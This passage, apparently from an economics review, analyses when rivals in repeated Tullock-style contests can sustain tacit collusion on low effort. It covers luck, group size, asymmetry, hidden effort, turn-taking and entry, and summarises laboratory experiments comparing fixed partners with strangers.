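Theorists disagree about whether luck helps rivals collude. Shaffer and Shogren (2008), in *Infinitely repeated contests*, model greater luck as a lower exponent r and, according to Boudreau and Shunda, find that it makes collusion harder. The minimum discount factor for full collusion, n/(n + r), likewise rises as r falls. A lower r makes the one-shot contest less wasteful, so returning to it is a weaker punishment, while a player who breaks full collusion still wins the whole prize.

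Boudreau and Shunda reach the opposite result by adding a constant α to each player's effort. A player who spends xᵢ wins with probability

(xᵢ + α)/((x₁ + α) + (x₂ + α) + … + (xₙ + α)),

as if the organiser of a raffle gave every player α free tickets. In the one-shot equilibrium, each player spends (n − 1)V/n² − α and expects V/n² + α.

Take two players, a prize of 100 and a constant of 4. In the one-shot equilibrium each spends 21 and expects 29. If both spend nothing, each expects 50. The best breach is to spend 12, which gives the breaker 16 of the 20 tickets, an 80 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 68. The critical discount factor is

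(68 − 50)/(68 − 29) = 18/39,

or about 0.46, compared with 0.67 when the constant is zero.

The two models differ in how much a small deviation raises the chance of winning. With an exponent, one unit of effort against a rival who spends nothing wins for certain, however small r is. With a constant of 4, the same unit raises the chance of winning from one half to five ninths. The constant also makes the punishment milder, but it reduces the gain from deviating by more.

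Free tickets work like partial collusion. If two players competed for 100 without free tickets and agreed to spend 4 each, Deck and colleagues' formula would give the same critical value of 18/39. In both cases, a player who deviates faces a rival who already holds four tickets, and the gain from deviating is the same whether the rival bought them or got them free.

The result for the exponent is also less general than it looks. Suppose two players compete for 120 and agree to spend 3.3 each. Lowering r from 1 to 0.5 then reduces the critical value from 0.5 to about 0.46. Part of the reason is that the agreement now cuts effort by less, since equilibrium effort falls from 30 to 15. The lower r also reduces the gain from breaking the agreement when the rival spends a positive amount.

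So whether noise helps sustain low effort depends on what happens when one side makes a token effort and the other makes none. A firm that files the only application for a licence may well win even if the application is minimal, and the exponent is the better model of such a contest. A candidate who prints a single leaflet gains very little even if the opponent doesn't campaign, because most voters have other reasons for their choice, so the constant is the better model there.

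### The number of rivals and the size of the prize

In the lottery contest, the critical value n/(n + 1) rises with each added player because each player gets a smaller share of the gain from collusion, while a player who defects still takes the whole prize. Shaffer and Shogren likewise list additional players among the complications that break up a tacit partnership.

Boudreau and Shunda find that with a constant the effect can go either way. In their example, with a prize of 100 and a constant of 0.9, the critical value rises from 0.58 for two players to 0.84 for ten, peaks at about 0.91 with roughly forty, and then falls to 0.70 with a hundred. Collusion is easier to sustain with a hundred players than with forty because the players have little spending to give up. Each of the hundred spends only 0.09 in the one-shot equilibrium, so an agreement to spend nothing raises the expected payoff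 only from 0.91 to 1.

In the lottery contest, the size of the prize doesn't affect whether collusion can be sustained, because V cancels out of the condition. If a constant is added to each player's effort, a larger prize makes collusion harder, because the constant is smaller relative to the effort the prize attracts. With two players and a constant of 4, the critical discount factor rises from 0.46 for a prize of 100 to 0.57 for a prize of 400, and approaches 2/3 as the prize grows. If lobbyists avoid competing for small favours but compete for large ones, this is one possible reason.

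In both models, whether players can sustain collusion also depends on how the prize changes over time. If the prize shrinks by a tenth each round, so do future payoffs, and players in effect discount by 0.9δ instead of δ. Two players in a lottery contest then need a discount factor of at least 0.74, instead of 0.67, for full collusion. Shaffer and Shogren name a shrinking prize as another threat to cooperation.

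### Unequal rivals

In a single contest, unequal rivals spend less in total than equal ones. Amegashie (2005), in *Asymmetry and Collusion in Infinitely Repeated Contests*, argues that repetition can reverse this, because more equal players can sustain collusion more easily. Boudreau and Shunda describe a 2006 version of the paper as showing that asymmetry makes collusion easier, but the grim-trigger condition for even odds supports Amegashie's original claim.

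Let s be the stronger player's valuation as a share of the two valuations added together. In the one-shot equilibrium of the lottery contest, the stronger player wins with probability s and expects a fraction s² of their own valuation. Full collusion at even odds gives them half of it, and a breach gives them all of it. They keep the agreement if

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − s²)).

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain low effort is 2/3 for equal valuations and 0.78 for valuations of 120 and 80. It reaches 1 when the stronger player values the prize about 2.4 times as highly as the weaker, the same ratio at which Corchón found that the stronger side prefers a fight to even odds. Beyond that ratio, low effort at even odds can't be sustained however patient the players are.

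Amegashie's reversal is that unequal prize values can raise total spending in a repeated contest, although they lower it in a single contest. Consider two players with a discount factor of 0.7 who use a grim trigger and will collude only by spending nothing and accepting even odds. If both value the prize at 100, they can sustain zero spending, whereas they would spend 50 in total in a single contest. If they value it at 120 and 80, the agreement fails and they spend 48 in total per contest.

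Unequal rivals can do better by agreeing on unequal odds, which they can produce with token efforts in the right proportion. Suppose the stronger player wins with probability p under the agreement and s in the one-shot equilibrium. The stronger player then needs a discount factor of at least (1 − p)/(1 − s²), and the weaker one needs at least p/(1 − (1 − s)²). For valuations of 300 and 100, the discount factor that both players need is lowest when the stronger player has a 68 per cent chance of winning. It is then 0.73, still above the 0.67 that equal players need. The Nash bargaining solution, one standard of fairness, would give the stronger player a 75 per cent chance, but the weaker player would then need a discount factor of 0.8.

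*Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* looks at a similar problem among firms with different costs. It finds that firms can credibly agree on punishments that hit even the most efficient firm as hard as possible. Whenever equal firms could collude, unequal ones can then sustain some collusion too, although efficient collusion remains harder for them. This contrasts with the usual view that the more efficient firm breaks up a cartel because it gains more from cheating and fears retaliation less. The result may not carry over fully to contests, because a player who values the prize at 100 would have to spend 300 to deny any profit to a rival who values it at 300, and would need a very large reward afterwards to be willing to do it.

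### One prize and many moves

Yang (1993), in *Cooperation by credible threats*, and Leininger and Yang (1994), in *Dynamic rent-seeking games*, analyse contests for a single prize in which players observe each other's spending and take turns either adding to their own or leaving it unchanged. According to Boudreau and Shunda's summary, if the turns can go on forever, a strategy resembling tit for tat can keep equilibrium spending low, possibly at the minimum. Each player leaves their spending unchanged as long as the other does, and answers an increase with an increase. Because the rival always has another turn, neither player can expect to gain a lasting lead.

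When a contest has a deadline, however, early restraint does not reduce final effort, because neither player can promise not to spend more later. Romano and Yildirim (2005), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, study two players who choose effort simultaneously in each of a finite number of periods and can only add to what they have already spent. They mention campaign contributions before a vote on a fixed date as an example. In the last period, each player raises their total spending to the best response. If two equal rivals for a prize of 120 have spent 10 each by then, both add 20 and finish at the one-shot equilibrium of 30.

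When players value the prize unequally, the chance to spend early can even raise total effort, because the player who values it more may spend heavily at the start to discourage the other. For valuations of 120 and 80, the formulas of Romano and Yildirim allow any outcome from the one-shot equilibrium, where the stronger player spends 28.8 and the weaker 19.2, to one where they spend 45 and 15. Total effort ranges from 48 to 60, so seeing each other's spending is not enough to produce restraint.

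### Many equilibria and no way to choose

A discount factor above the critical value allows low effort but doesn't make it likely. Two players who each expect the other to spend 30 in every round do best to spend 30, however patient they are. Many outcomes between that one and the lowest sustainable effort are also possible. In Deck and colleagues' example, with a prize of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.6, a grim trigger can support any agreed effort from 5.1 to just below the one-shot level of 250.

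Repetition can also support more effort than a single contest would. Tullock conjectured in 1988 that repeated contests might be more wasteful, and an example shows that he could be right. Suppose two players each spend 40 in every round on a prize of 120, with a discount factor of 0.8, and punish any departure with one round at 120 each before they return to 40. Each expects 20 a round, or a discounted total of 100. The best departure is to spend about 29, which pays 21.4 at once but leads to a punishment that makes the game worth only 20 from the next round on, for a discounted total of 37.4. Neither player gains by departing, or by skipping the punishment, which would be worth 16 instead of 20. Both therefore keep spending a third more than in the one-shot equilibrium because each expects retaliation for spending less.

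The folk theorem implies that if players are patient enough, almost any division of payoffs is possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In a two-player contest, each player can force the other's payoff down to zero, so patient players could end up anywhere from full collusion to spending effort worth nearly the whole prize.

Shaffer and Shogren (2008), in *Repeated Contests*, try to say something that holds across all these outcomes. They describe the degree of cooperation by a number λ and find that in a contest between equal players each spends

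r(n − 1)(1 − λ)V/n².

At λ = 0 this is the one-shot equilibrium, and at λ = 1 it is full collusion. Total effort as a share of the prize rises with the number of players and with r, and does not depend on the prize's size. Shaffer and Shogren take the result as evidence against Tullock's conjecture because, they argue, repetition should generally make players more cooperative. But that is an expectation about λ, which the model doesn't determine. Spending 40 where the one-shot equilibrium is 30 corresponds to a λ of –1/3. Shaffer and Shogren acknowledge that their approach gives no theoretical basis for choosing among equilibria.

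When full collusion is one of several equilibria, players' beliefs about each other may determine whether they attempt it. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 120, and each will either follow a grim trigger that starts at zero or spend 30 in every round, without knowing which the other will do. At a discount factor of 0.8, starting at zero is the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is above 25 per cent. At the critical value of 2/3, that chance must be above 50 per cent. Full collusion is an equilibrium at both discount factors, but a cautious player has much more reason to avoid it at 2/3.

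Brookins and colleagues tested two of the theory's predictions in the laboratory: players should cooperate more when they expect more rounds, and more when the end is uncertain than when it is fixed. The first prediction also assumes that people collude more often when collusion is easier to sustain, which the equilibrium conditions don't imply.

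## Theory of what undermines an agreement: hidden effort and new entrants

The critical discount factors above assume that players see any breach by the next round and that no new players enter. In many contests, however, players can see who won but not how much effort others made. For example, a firm learns that its rival got the licence, but not how many hours the rival's lobbyists worked for it.

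### Stigler's problem of secret cheating

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argues that whether a group of firms can keep prices high depends on how well it can police its agreement. A firm that secretly undercuts the agreed price earns more than one that keeps to it. Its rivals seldom see the secret price, so they have to infer it from the customers they lose, but customers also switch suppliers for other reasons. Stigler considered a market with ten sellers and a hundred customers, nine in ten of whom normally return to their usual supplier. He calculated that a firm could raise its sales by about 5 per cent at the expense of each rival, or roughly 50 per cent in all, before any single rival had grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the limit fell to about 29 per cent.

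*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to gambling with a die that may be loaded. Someone who loses 20 rounds out of 50, when chance predicts 15, may just be unlucky, but someone who loses 400 out of 1,000 should stop playing.

Stigler extended the argument to rivalry over things other than price. Advertising is visible, so firms can police an agreement to limit it. He expected more competition where detection is harder, as with patent licensing arrangements.

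### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

Suppose that two players in a lottery contest for a prize of V agree to spend V/16 each. If the prize is 120, each spends 7.5 and expects to earn 52.5 a round. A player who cheats does best by spending 3V/16, or 22.5, which wins three times in four and raises the expected payoff to 67.5. The other player then expects to earn 22.5, less than the 30 each would expect without an agreement. If effort were visible, a grim trigger would sustain this agreement at any discount factor of 0.4 or more.

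Now suppose that the players see only who wins. An honest rival wins half the time. A win by the suspect is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is cheating as if not, and a loss is half as likely. Each win multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5, and each loss halves them. Against a real cheat, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

¾ ln 1.5 + ¼ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.131

per round. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 23 rounds on average. By then the cheat has gained 15 × 23 = 345, nearly three whole prizes. A laboratory game with a continuation probability of 0.8 has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. Two candidates who met every four years would need most of a century.

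A cheat who spends 11.25 instead of 22.5 is even harder to detect. They win three times in five and keep more than half of the gain from cheating, but the evidence against them takes about 149 rounds to reach 20 to 1.

Hidden effort also changes how luck affects collusion. In Boudreau and Shunda's model, where effort is visible, giving every player free tickets makes collusion easier. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, raising each player's free tickets from 4 to 9 lowers the critical discount factor from 0.46 to 0.33. If the players see only who wins, the same change lengthens the wait for 20-to-1 evidence of cheating from about 16 rounds to about 36.

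### The cost of punishing on suspicion

Players can act sooner if they accept weaker evidence. Suppose the two players have agreed to spend 7.5 each, but both switch to 30 for ten rounds whenever either wins several times in a row, and then go back to 7.5.

| Wins in a row that start a punishment | Evidence from the run alone | Average wait for such a run by a cheat | Average wait for such a run between honest players | Honest player's average payoff |
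|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 5.5 rounds | 7 rounds | 39.3 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 13 rounds | 31 rounds | 47.0 |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 36 rounds | 255 rounds | 51.7 |

Honest players would average 52.5 without false alarms and 30 without an agreement. Punishing after three straight wins eliminates nearly three fifths of the gain from colluding, even if nobody cheats.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed why a cartel may accept such losses. In their model, each firm chooses its output and then sees the market price, which also depends on random demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they return to the competitive output of the Cournot model for a fixed time and then resume the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the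 two effects balance.

No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war starts because demand is weak, and the firms know this. They still carry out the price war, because if they ignored low prices, each of them would have a reason to overproduce. They also give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter. Green and Porter concluded that recurring price wars do not prove that a cartel has failed. By the same reasoning, an occasional burst of heavy spending between two contestants could be part of a working agreement.

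### Why contests are harder to police than markets

Shared punishments work less well in a contest than in a price cartel, because the contest result that would trigger one always benefits a player. If only the winner's name is public, one player's suspicious loss is the other's win, whereas a low price hurts every firm in a cartel.

Suppose that a win by player A starts a punishment that costs each player 40 in later rounds. With a prize of 120, A gains 80 from winning. B gains 160, because a win for B also prevents the punishment. A then spends about 18, and B spends about 36, more than the 30 B would spend with no agreement. If a win by either player started the punishment, it would follow no matter who won, so it would deter neither player.

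This means two identical players cannot use punishments that hurt both equally to sustain equal efforts below the one-shot equilibrium, however patient they are. They will spend equal amounts only if they stand to gain the same amount from winning. Under such punishments, their gains are equal only if later payoffs don't depend on who won, and then each player does best to spend 30, the one-shot equilibrium effort. The argument applies in every round, so the rules in the table fail too. They punish players after false alarms without stopping anyone from cheating.

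*Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* has a similar result: bidders who see only who won past auctions cannot collude at all if their strategies are not allowed to single out individuals by name. In *Full Collusion with Entry and Incomplete Information*, Patra and Sekiguchi (2021) study two firms that pay to enter a market in each period, and find that an undetectable deviation may rule out full collusion however patient the firms are. A contest with a known winner is closer to Stigler's setting, where prices are secret and sales are public, than to Green and Porter's. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that the two settings differ and that Stigler's has been studied much less.

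Green and Porter's method could still work in a contest if there were some public sign of total effort. For example, both sides could learn from a rough annual figure for all lobbying on an issue that somebody had spent more, but not who. Better information doesn't always favour collusion, though. In experiments described in Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies*, letting employees watch each other work strengthened either collusion or competition, depending on the workplace culture.

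### Taking turns

Contestants can avoid the problem by making the winner give something up later. Bidders who take turns winning do this without money, because future profit passes from the current winner to the others (Aoyagi 2007). According to Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz's *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, such transfers work almost as well as cash payments if the bidders are patient and communicate before each auction.

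In a Tullock contest, two players can take turns winning if the designated winner spends a token amount and the other spends nothing. The designated winner then wins for certain, so a win by the other player proves a breach, and that one round is better evidence than the 23 rounds in the earlier example.

The player whose turn it is to wait bears the strain. If the token is negligible, that player gets V in the next round and in every second round after it, which is worth δV/(1 − δ²). Breaking the agreement brings V now and, under a grim trigger, V/4 in every later round. Waiting is at least as good if

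δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1 + δ/(4(1 − δ)),

which simplifies to 3δ² + 3δ ≥ 4. This gives the critical value of about 0.76 mentioned earlier, against 0.67 for equal sharing with observed effort. With a prize of 120 and a discount factor of 0.8, waiting is worth 267 and cheating 240. At 0.7, waiting is worth 165 and cheating 190.

The threshold is still 0.76 if the token is one unit and a player who cheats but loses can go unnoticed. With four players, the threshold rises to about 0.86 if they take turns, compared with 0.80 if they share equally, because the player who has just won must wait three rounds for another turn.

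In *Collusion when players take turns*, Corchón, Correa-Lopera and Moreno (2026) analyse the same kind of arrangement between two rivals for a contract or an office, in which the loser makes a ludicrous proposal or none. They too find that a grim trigger supports alternation only for some ranges of the discount factor.

*Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2013) contains the nearest published model of a repeated contest with hidden effort. A player's chance of winning rises with their own effort and falls with everyone else's, but the model does not use Tullock's function, and sometimes nobody wins. The players do best jointly when one of them makes full effort and the others make none, so they take turns here too, though the designated winner works hard instead of spending a token amount.

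The organiser in this model cannot see effort and chooses what to announce. If the organiser says only whether somebody won, a breach shows up as more rounds without a winner, and the players have to punish every breach in the same way. If the organiser names the winner, a win by someone who was supposed to sit out reveals that player's breach. With two players, van der Schaar and colleagues find that naming the winner always supports a larger set of efficient equilibria. When the players' efforts interfere with each other to certain degrees, no efficient equilibrium is possible unless the organiser names the winner. An organiser who wants competition can therefore withhold information, which Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues list in *Collusive Market Allocations* among a buyer's defences against suppliers who divide up customers.

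With a prize of 120 and a discount factor of 0.8, taking turns is worth 333 to the player who goes first and 267 to the player who goes second. If the players competed for the first turn, each would spend about 17 once, and little after that. They could also let chance decide who goes first, as in the model of Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*. In a laboratory experiment, Zhao (2021), in *Taking turns in continuous time*, found that a signal both players can see greatly helps them to alternate.

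Taking turns works less well when the value of the prize changes from round to round, because a player may be asked to wait just when winning would be worth most. Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, study a game in which only one of two players should enter, and find turn taking likely when the private value of entering varies little. Luck also makes cheating hard to detect. If both players hold four free tickets and the designated winner buys one more, the other player still wins four times in nine, so a win by that player does not prove that they secretly bought tickets.

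The waiting player is also tempted to cheat because a small effort is enough to beat a token one. A bidding ring studied by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner dealt with the equivalent problem by hiding the designated winner's bid from the designated losers. Similarly, a contestant could occasionally make a large effort without warning, so that a rival could never count on winning with a small one.

### New entrants

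Low effort makes a contest more profitable, which attracts newcomers. Stigler noted that the price a cartel can charge depends on how easily others can enter its industry. Green and Porter avoided the issue by assuming a stable industry.

Suppose a prize is worth 120 and each contestant must pay 10 to enter each round, for instance to prepare an application. Anyone may enter, everyone is alike and risk-neutral, and people keep entering as long as they do not expect to lose money. In the one-shot equilibrium, each of n contestants expects to gain 120/n² after effort but before the entry cost. That is 13.3 with three contestants and 7.5 with four, so three enter. Together they spend 80 on effort and 30 on entry, which leaves them a combined expected profit of 10.

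If all entrants instead spend nothing and have equal odds, each expects 120/n, which covers the entry cost for up to twelve contestants. With twelve, entry costs total 120, the whole prize. Effort has fallen from 80 to zero, but the contestants as a group are worse off than if they had competed, because the added entry costs exceed the savings on effort. A researcher who measured only lobbying expenditure would miss this loss and conclude that collusion had fully succeeded.

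The twelve could not keep such an agreement without outside enforcement, because each earns nothing from it after paying to enter, while a breach would bring in about 110. With a discount factor of 0.9, even the threat of earning nothing forever after a breach can sustain the agreement among at most five contestants. Five each earn 14 a round, worth 140 after discounting, which is more than a breach would bring in. A sixth contestant lowers this to 10 a round, worth 100, so the agreement fails well before entry has used up the prize.

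Existing contestants could try to keep newcomers out by spending more. To make a newcomer expect a loss, they would together have to spend about 61 in every round, whether or not anyone entered. Two contestants competing without an agreement would spend 60 between them, so keeping newcomers out this way would eliminate the savings from colluding.

A higher entry cost makes it cheaper for them to keep newcomers out. At a cost of 15, the one-shot equilibrium supports only two contestants. They can spend nothing and threaten to compete if a third arrives, who would then expect to earn 13.3 before the entry cost and so lose money. If the threat works, each of the two earns 45 a round after the entry cost, instead of the 15 they would earn by competing. If they instead shared the prize with every entrant, there would be eight contestants and none would make a profit.

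The threat to compete is weaker than it looks, because the newcomer has already paid to enter by the time the others must respond. Competing then gives each of the three an expected 13.3, while sharing would give each 40. A newcomer who expects the other two to share for this reason will enter anyway. Contestants are safer when outsiders face a barrier that doesn't depend on threats, such as a fixed number of licences to bid. Most lawsuits have such a barrier, since a stranger cannot join a dispute just because the two sides have stopped spending on it.

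## Experiments with the same rivals and a known end

In many contest experiments, players know from the start how many rounds they will play. Backward induction then rules out any agreement on low effort, but people don't always reason that way. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, players who keep the same partner often cooperate until near the end.

Contestants have good reason to try the same. Suppose three players compete 60 times for a prize of 1,000. Each expects to earn 111 a round in the one-shot equilibrium and 333 under full collusion. A player who breaks full collusion gains an extra 667 in that round. If the others then go back to the equilibrium, the player loses 222 in every later round, which cancels the gain after three rounds. A player who expects the other two to keep their effort low until the last few rounds therefore does better to do the same for most of the game.

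### Partners and strangers

Experimenters test for tacit collusion by comparing partners, who face the same rivals in every round, with strangers, who get new rivals each round. Strangers' rivals are usually drawn at random from the same session, so they can't build a reputation or reciprocate. If people collude, partners should spend less than strangers and choose amounts below the one-shot equilibrium more often, and their spending should rise as the end approaches.

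Spending tends to fall with experience, whoever the rivals are. Without the strangers for comparison, an experimenter who saw partners cut their spending over 60 rounds could not tell whether collusion or learning had caused the fall.

Fixed matching gives players a chance to collude, but it also lets them bear grudges or keep count of who is winning, which may push spending up. Comparing partners with strangers measures the combined effect. If both groups spend the same, perhaps nobody colluded, or perhaps collusion and rivalry cancelled out.

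### Three rivals over 60 rounds

Fallucchi and Renner (2016), in *Reputational Concerns in Repeated Rent Seeking Contests*, made this comparison with 237 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 60 rounds, three players competed in a lottery contest for 1,000 points. Each player also received 1,000 points a round to spend or keep. In the one-shot equilibrium, each player spends 222 points and the group spends 667.

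Some players saw everyone's spending and earnings after each round, and others saw only their own. The table shows average group spending. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if matching had no effect.

| Feedback after each round | Strangers | Partners | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's spending and earnings | 878 | 834 | 0.745 |
| Own results only | 915 | 1,131 | 0.030 |

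With full feedback, partners spent 5 per cent less than strangers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and still spent 25 per cent more than the equilibrium amount. Partners chose amounts below 222 in 42 per cent of their contests, compared with 51 per cent for strangers, although collusion should have made such low amounts more common among partners. Both groups began by spending more than the prize was worth and reduced their spending at about the same rate.

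Two details of the design made collusion harder. Nobody won the prize if nobody spent anything, so the best agreement was for the three players to take turns spending a single point while the other two spent nothing. And the results screen listed players by how much they had spent, so partners could not follow a particular rival from round to round. The test was also small, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. It compared ten groups of partners with six sessions of strangers, and each session of strangers counts as only one observation because everyone in it affects everyone else.

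Partners who saw only their own results spent more than the prize was worth, and on average each lost about 44 points a round compared with spending nothing. Their spending stayed high to the end. Spending by strangers with the same feedback also started high, but it fell steadily and settled just above the equilibrium.

Partners who couldn't see each other's effort spent nearly a quarter more than strangers, and theory gives no reason to expect this. It predicts that such partners will fail to collude, which they did, but also that they will then spend the same as strangers.

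### Keeping count of wins

Fallucchi and Renner attribute the difference to a desire for status. The winner of a round almost always earns the most, so players can tell who did best without seeing anyone else's spending. In a fixed group, someone who has won 5 of the first 30 rounds knows that the other two have won 25 between them, and may spend more to catch up. Among strangers, such a record means little because the current rivals have been playing against other people and don't know about it.

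Part of the evidence is how spending changed between rounds. When players saw only their own results, partners raised their spending by an average of 50 points after a loss and cut it by 99 after a win. Strangers raised theirs by 35 and cut it by 71. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The winner of a round is likely to have spent a lot in it, so spending would tend to fall after wins and rise after losses even if everyone picked amounts at random. Partners also reacted at least as strongly with full feedback, raising spending by 53 points after a loss and cutting it by 108 after a win, even though they did not outspend strangers in that condition.

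When players saw only their own results, partners raised their spending by 66 points after three losses in a row, and strangers by 35. With full feedback, the two groups reacted much alike. A regression comparing the response to three losses with the response to three wins puts partners' extra reaction at 62 points with own results only, which is statistically significant, and 36 points with full feedback, which is not. The standard errors are about 30 and 35, so the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Status remains a plausible explanation, but a direct test would have to change only whether partners can keep count of their wins.

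### Pairs

Collusion may be less likely in groups of three than in pairs, since in market experiments two firms often collude but larger numbers seldom do. In *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021) therefore ran lottery contests in pairs and in threes, with partners and strangers at each group size. In each of 25 rounds, their 180 students at the University of East Anglia competed for a prize of 180 tokens and could spend up to 180. The table gives average spending per player.

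| Group size | One-shot equilibrium | Strangers | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| 3 | 40 | 56.5 | 59.6 |

In pairs, partners spent about 5 tokens less than strangers, a difference that Baik and colleagues report as significant at the 1 per cent level. In threes, partners spent 3 tokens more than strangers, but the difference is not significant. Partners in pairs still spent significantly more than the equilibrium of 45 tokens, by 20 per cent. Meeting the same rival again seems to have made them waste less, but they did not collude in the theory's sense. After paying for effort, they each earned about 36 tokens a round on average, compared with 31 for strangers. They would have earned 45 in equilibrium and 90 under full collusion.

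Baik and colleagues argue that pairs did better because retaliation in a pair hits only the player who deserves it. Suppose three players have been spending 20 each and one of them jumps to 80. In the next round, another player retaliates by spending 80 while the other two spend 20. Those two now each have a one-in-six chance of winning instead of one in three, so the player who kept to the agreement suffers as much as the one who broke it. The player who kept to it may also mistake the punishment for a second breach and respond in kind, which is less likely in a pair.

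Players in groups of three may not have known which rival had bid high. The published account describes feedback on individual bids, but the results screen in the players' instructions shows only the group's total. In a pair, a player can work out the rival's bid by subtracting their own from the total.

The way players responded to each other also fits the argument. When a rival spent 10 more tokens, players in pairs spent 1.6 more in the next round, compared with 0.5 more in groups of three. The response was also stronger among partners than among strangers. But once a rival spends more than 45 tokens, a player who cares only about the next round would do best to spend less as the rival spends more. Spending in pairs also rose after round 20, and Baik and colleagues suggest that tacit collusion among partners was breaking down as the end approached.

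The result for pairs is less secure than its significance level suggests. It rests on four sessions, and standard errors calculated from so few clusters tend to be too small. The standard deviation among the 36 people in each condition was more than 20 tokens. If each person's average counted as one independent observation, the 5-token difference would be slightly smaller than its standard error. *Matching Protocol in Contest Experiments* (2013), an earlier working paper by the same three economists, reported no difference between partners and strangers.

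Pooled results from many experiments don't settle whether fixed matching, in which players face the same rivals every round, reduces spending. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, collected the average results of 30 studies of lottery contests. Players spent significantly more than the equilibrium in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72 per cent. In a regression that controlled for the number of players and the size of their budgets, fixed matching lowered the excess by about 8 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.65. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, analysed the same data with more controls and estimated an effect close to zero.

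The margin of error on that last estimate is about 24 percentage points, more than twice the 11-point effect that Baik and colleagues found in pairs. The regressions also estimate a single effect across all group sizes, so they could easily miss an effect that exists only in pairs. They do support using strangers as a control. Chowdhury and Marini find that people overspend more in contests they play only once than in repeated ones, even repeated ones with new rivals every round, and attribute the difference to experience.

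Results from related contests are similar. In an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their bid, Lugovskyy and colleagues found that partners bid less than strangers, though Fallucchi and Renner note that partners did not bid less than the equilibrium. According to Baik and colleagues, Vandegrift and Yavas found that partners exerted less effort and sabotaged each other less than strangers did in a tournament that allowed sabotage.

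### What players see of each other's spending

Stigler argued that rivals can police an agreement better when they can see what others do. In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (2013), Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton tested the effect of feedback on 123 students in fixed groups of three. Fallucchi and Renner later took their partner groups from this experiment, so the prize, the budget and the 60 rounds are the same. Some groups played a lottery contest and others a proportional-prize contest. The figures below are for the last 30 rounds, and the equilibrium is again 667.

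| Contest | Feedback | Average group spending | Contests in which spending exceeded the prize | Players who would have earned more by spending nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Own results only | 1,110 | 59% | 70% |
| Lottery | Everyone's | 752 | 26% | 27% |
| Proportional prize | Own results only | 657 | 6% | 0% |
| Proportional prize | Everyone's | 794 | 23% | 12% |

Full feedback cut spending by about a third in the lottery and raised it by about a fifth in the proportional-prize contest. Both effects were statistically significant.

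Fallucchi and colleagues attribute the reversal to what players can learn. In a proportional-prize contest, a player who spends 200 and receives 250 of the 1,000 points can work out that the group spent 800 and the rivals 600. The best response to 600 is about 175, so players can reach the equilibrium using only their own results. A lottery player who spends 200 and loses learns almost nothing about the rivals' spending, and can find the best response only if the experimenter reveals it.

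Full feedback also lets players copy whoever earned the most, which is a bad idea in a proportional-prize contest because it drives total spending up towards the full value of the prize. The biggest spender earns the most as long as the group spends less than the prize is worth. For example, if three players spend 100, 200 and 300 on a prize worth 1,000, they gain 67, 133 and 200 after subtracting what they spent. Fallucchi and colleagues estimated how much players moved towards the best response and how much towards the top earner's choice. In the proportional-prize contest with full feedback, copying the top earner had the larger weight (0.27 against 0.19). In the lottery, the best response had the larger weight (0.37 against 0.18), perhaps because players could see that the winner had partly been lucky.

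None of this is collusion, since the lowest average, 657, is only just below the equilibrium, and individual choices were spread around it instead of bunching near zero. Fallucchi and colleagues found no sign of collusion in either proportional-prize treatment. Seeing what rivals spent seems to have helped lottery players to stop overspending, but not to enforce an agreement.

In the later data, strangers in the lottery who saw only their own results could not work out a best response either, yet their spending fell to just above the equilibrium. Missing information therefore can't be the whole reason partners kept spending so much. It seems to raise spending most when the rivals stay the same, because among strangers full feedback lowered average group spending only from 915 to 878.

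Other experiments suggest that feedback matters less in some settings. Mago and colleagues put players in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds and found spending at 194 per cent of the equilibrium without feedback on rivals and 189 per cent with it. Fallucchi and colleagues suspect that 20 rounds were too few, because the difference in their own experiment was not yet significant at that point. Shupp rematched players every round and found spending at about 70 per cent of the equilibrium with either kind of feedback. But players in that experiment could spend at most 40, and the equilibrium was 27, so they had little room to overspend.

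In a follow-up, Fallucchi and colleagues let lottery players divide their spending between public tokens, which rivals could see, and hidden private ones. Both cost the same and counted equally towards winning. The public share of spending fell from 32 per cent in the first 30 rounds to 13 per cent in the last 30. Average group spending was 1,248, about as high as when players saw only their own results.

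Contestants might still accept full disclosure if they could have it. A player who bought 10 public tokens could also have bought 500 private ones, so a small public purchase didn't prove restraint. Laws that require disclosure of only some campaign or lobbying spending would face a similar problem.

### Spending below the equilibrium without collusion

Average spending can fall below the equilibrium even when players have little chance to collude. In *Framing and Repeated Competition* (Masiliūnas and Nax, 2020), pairs played a proportional-prize contest for 20 rounds, and the pairs changed every round. The equilibrium was 250. With the usual contest wording, in which players bought "contest tokens" to win a share of a "prize", average spending was 249. With neutral wording, in which they chose an "action", it was 214, 14 per cent below the equilibrium. The difference was significant over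 all rounds but not at the end of the game.

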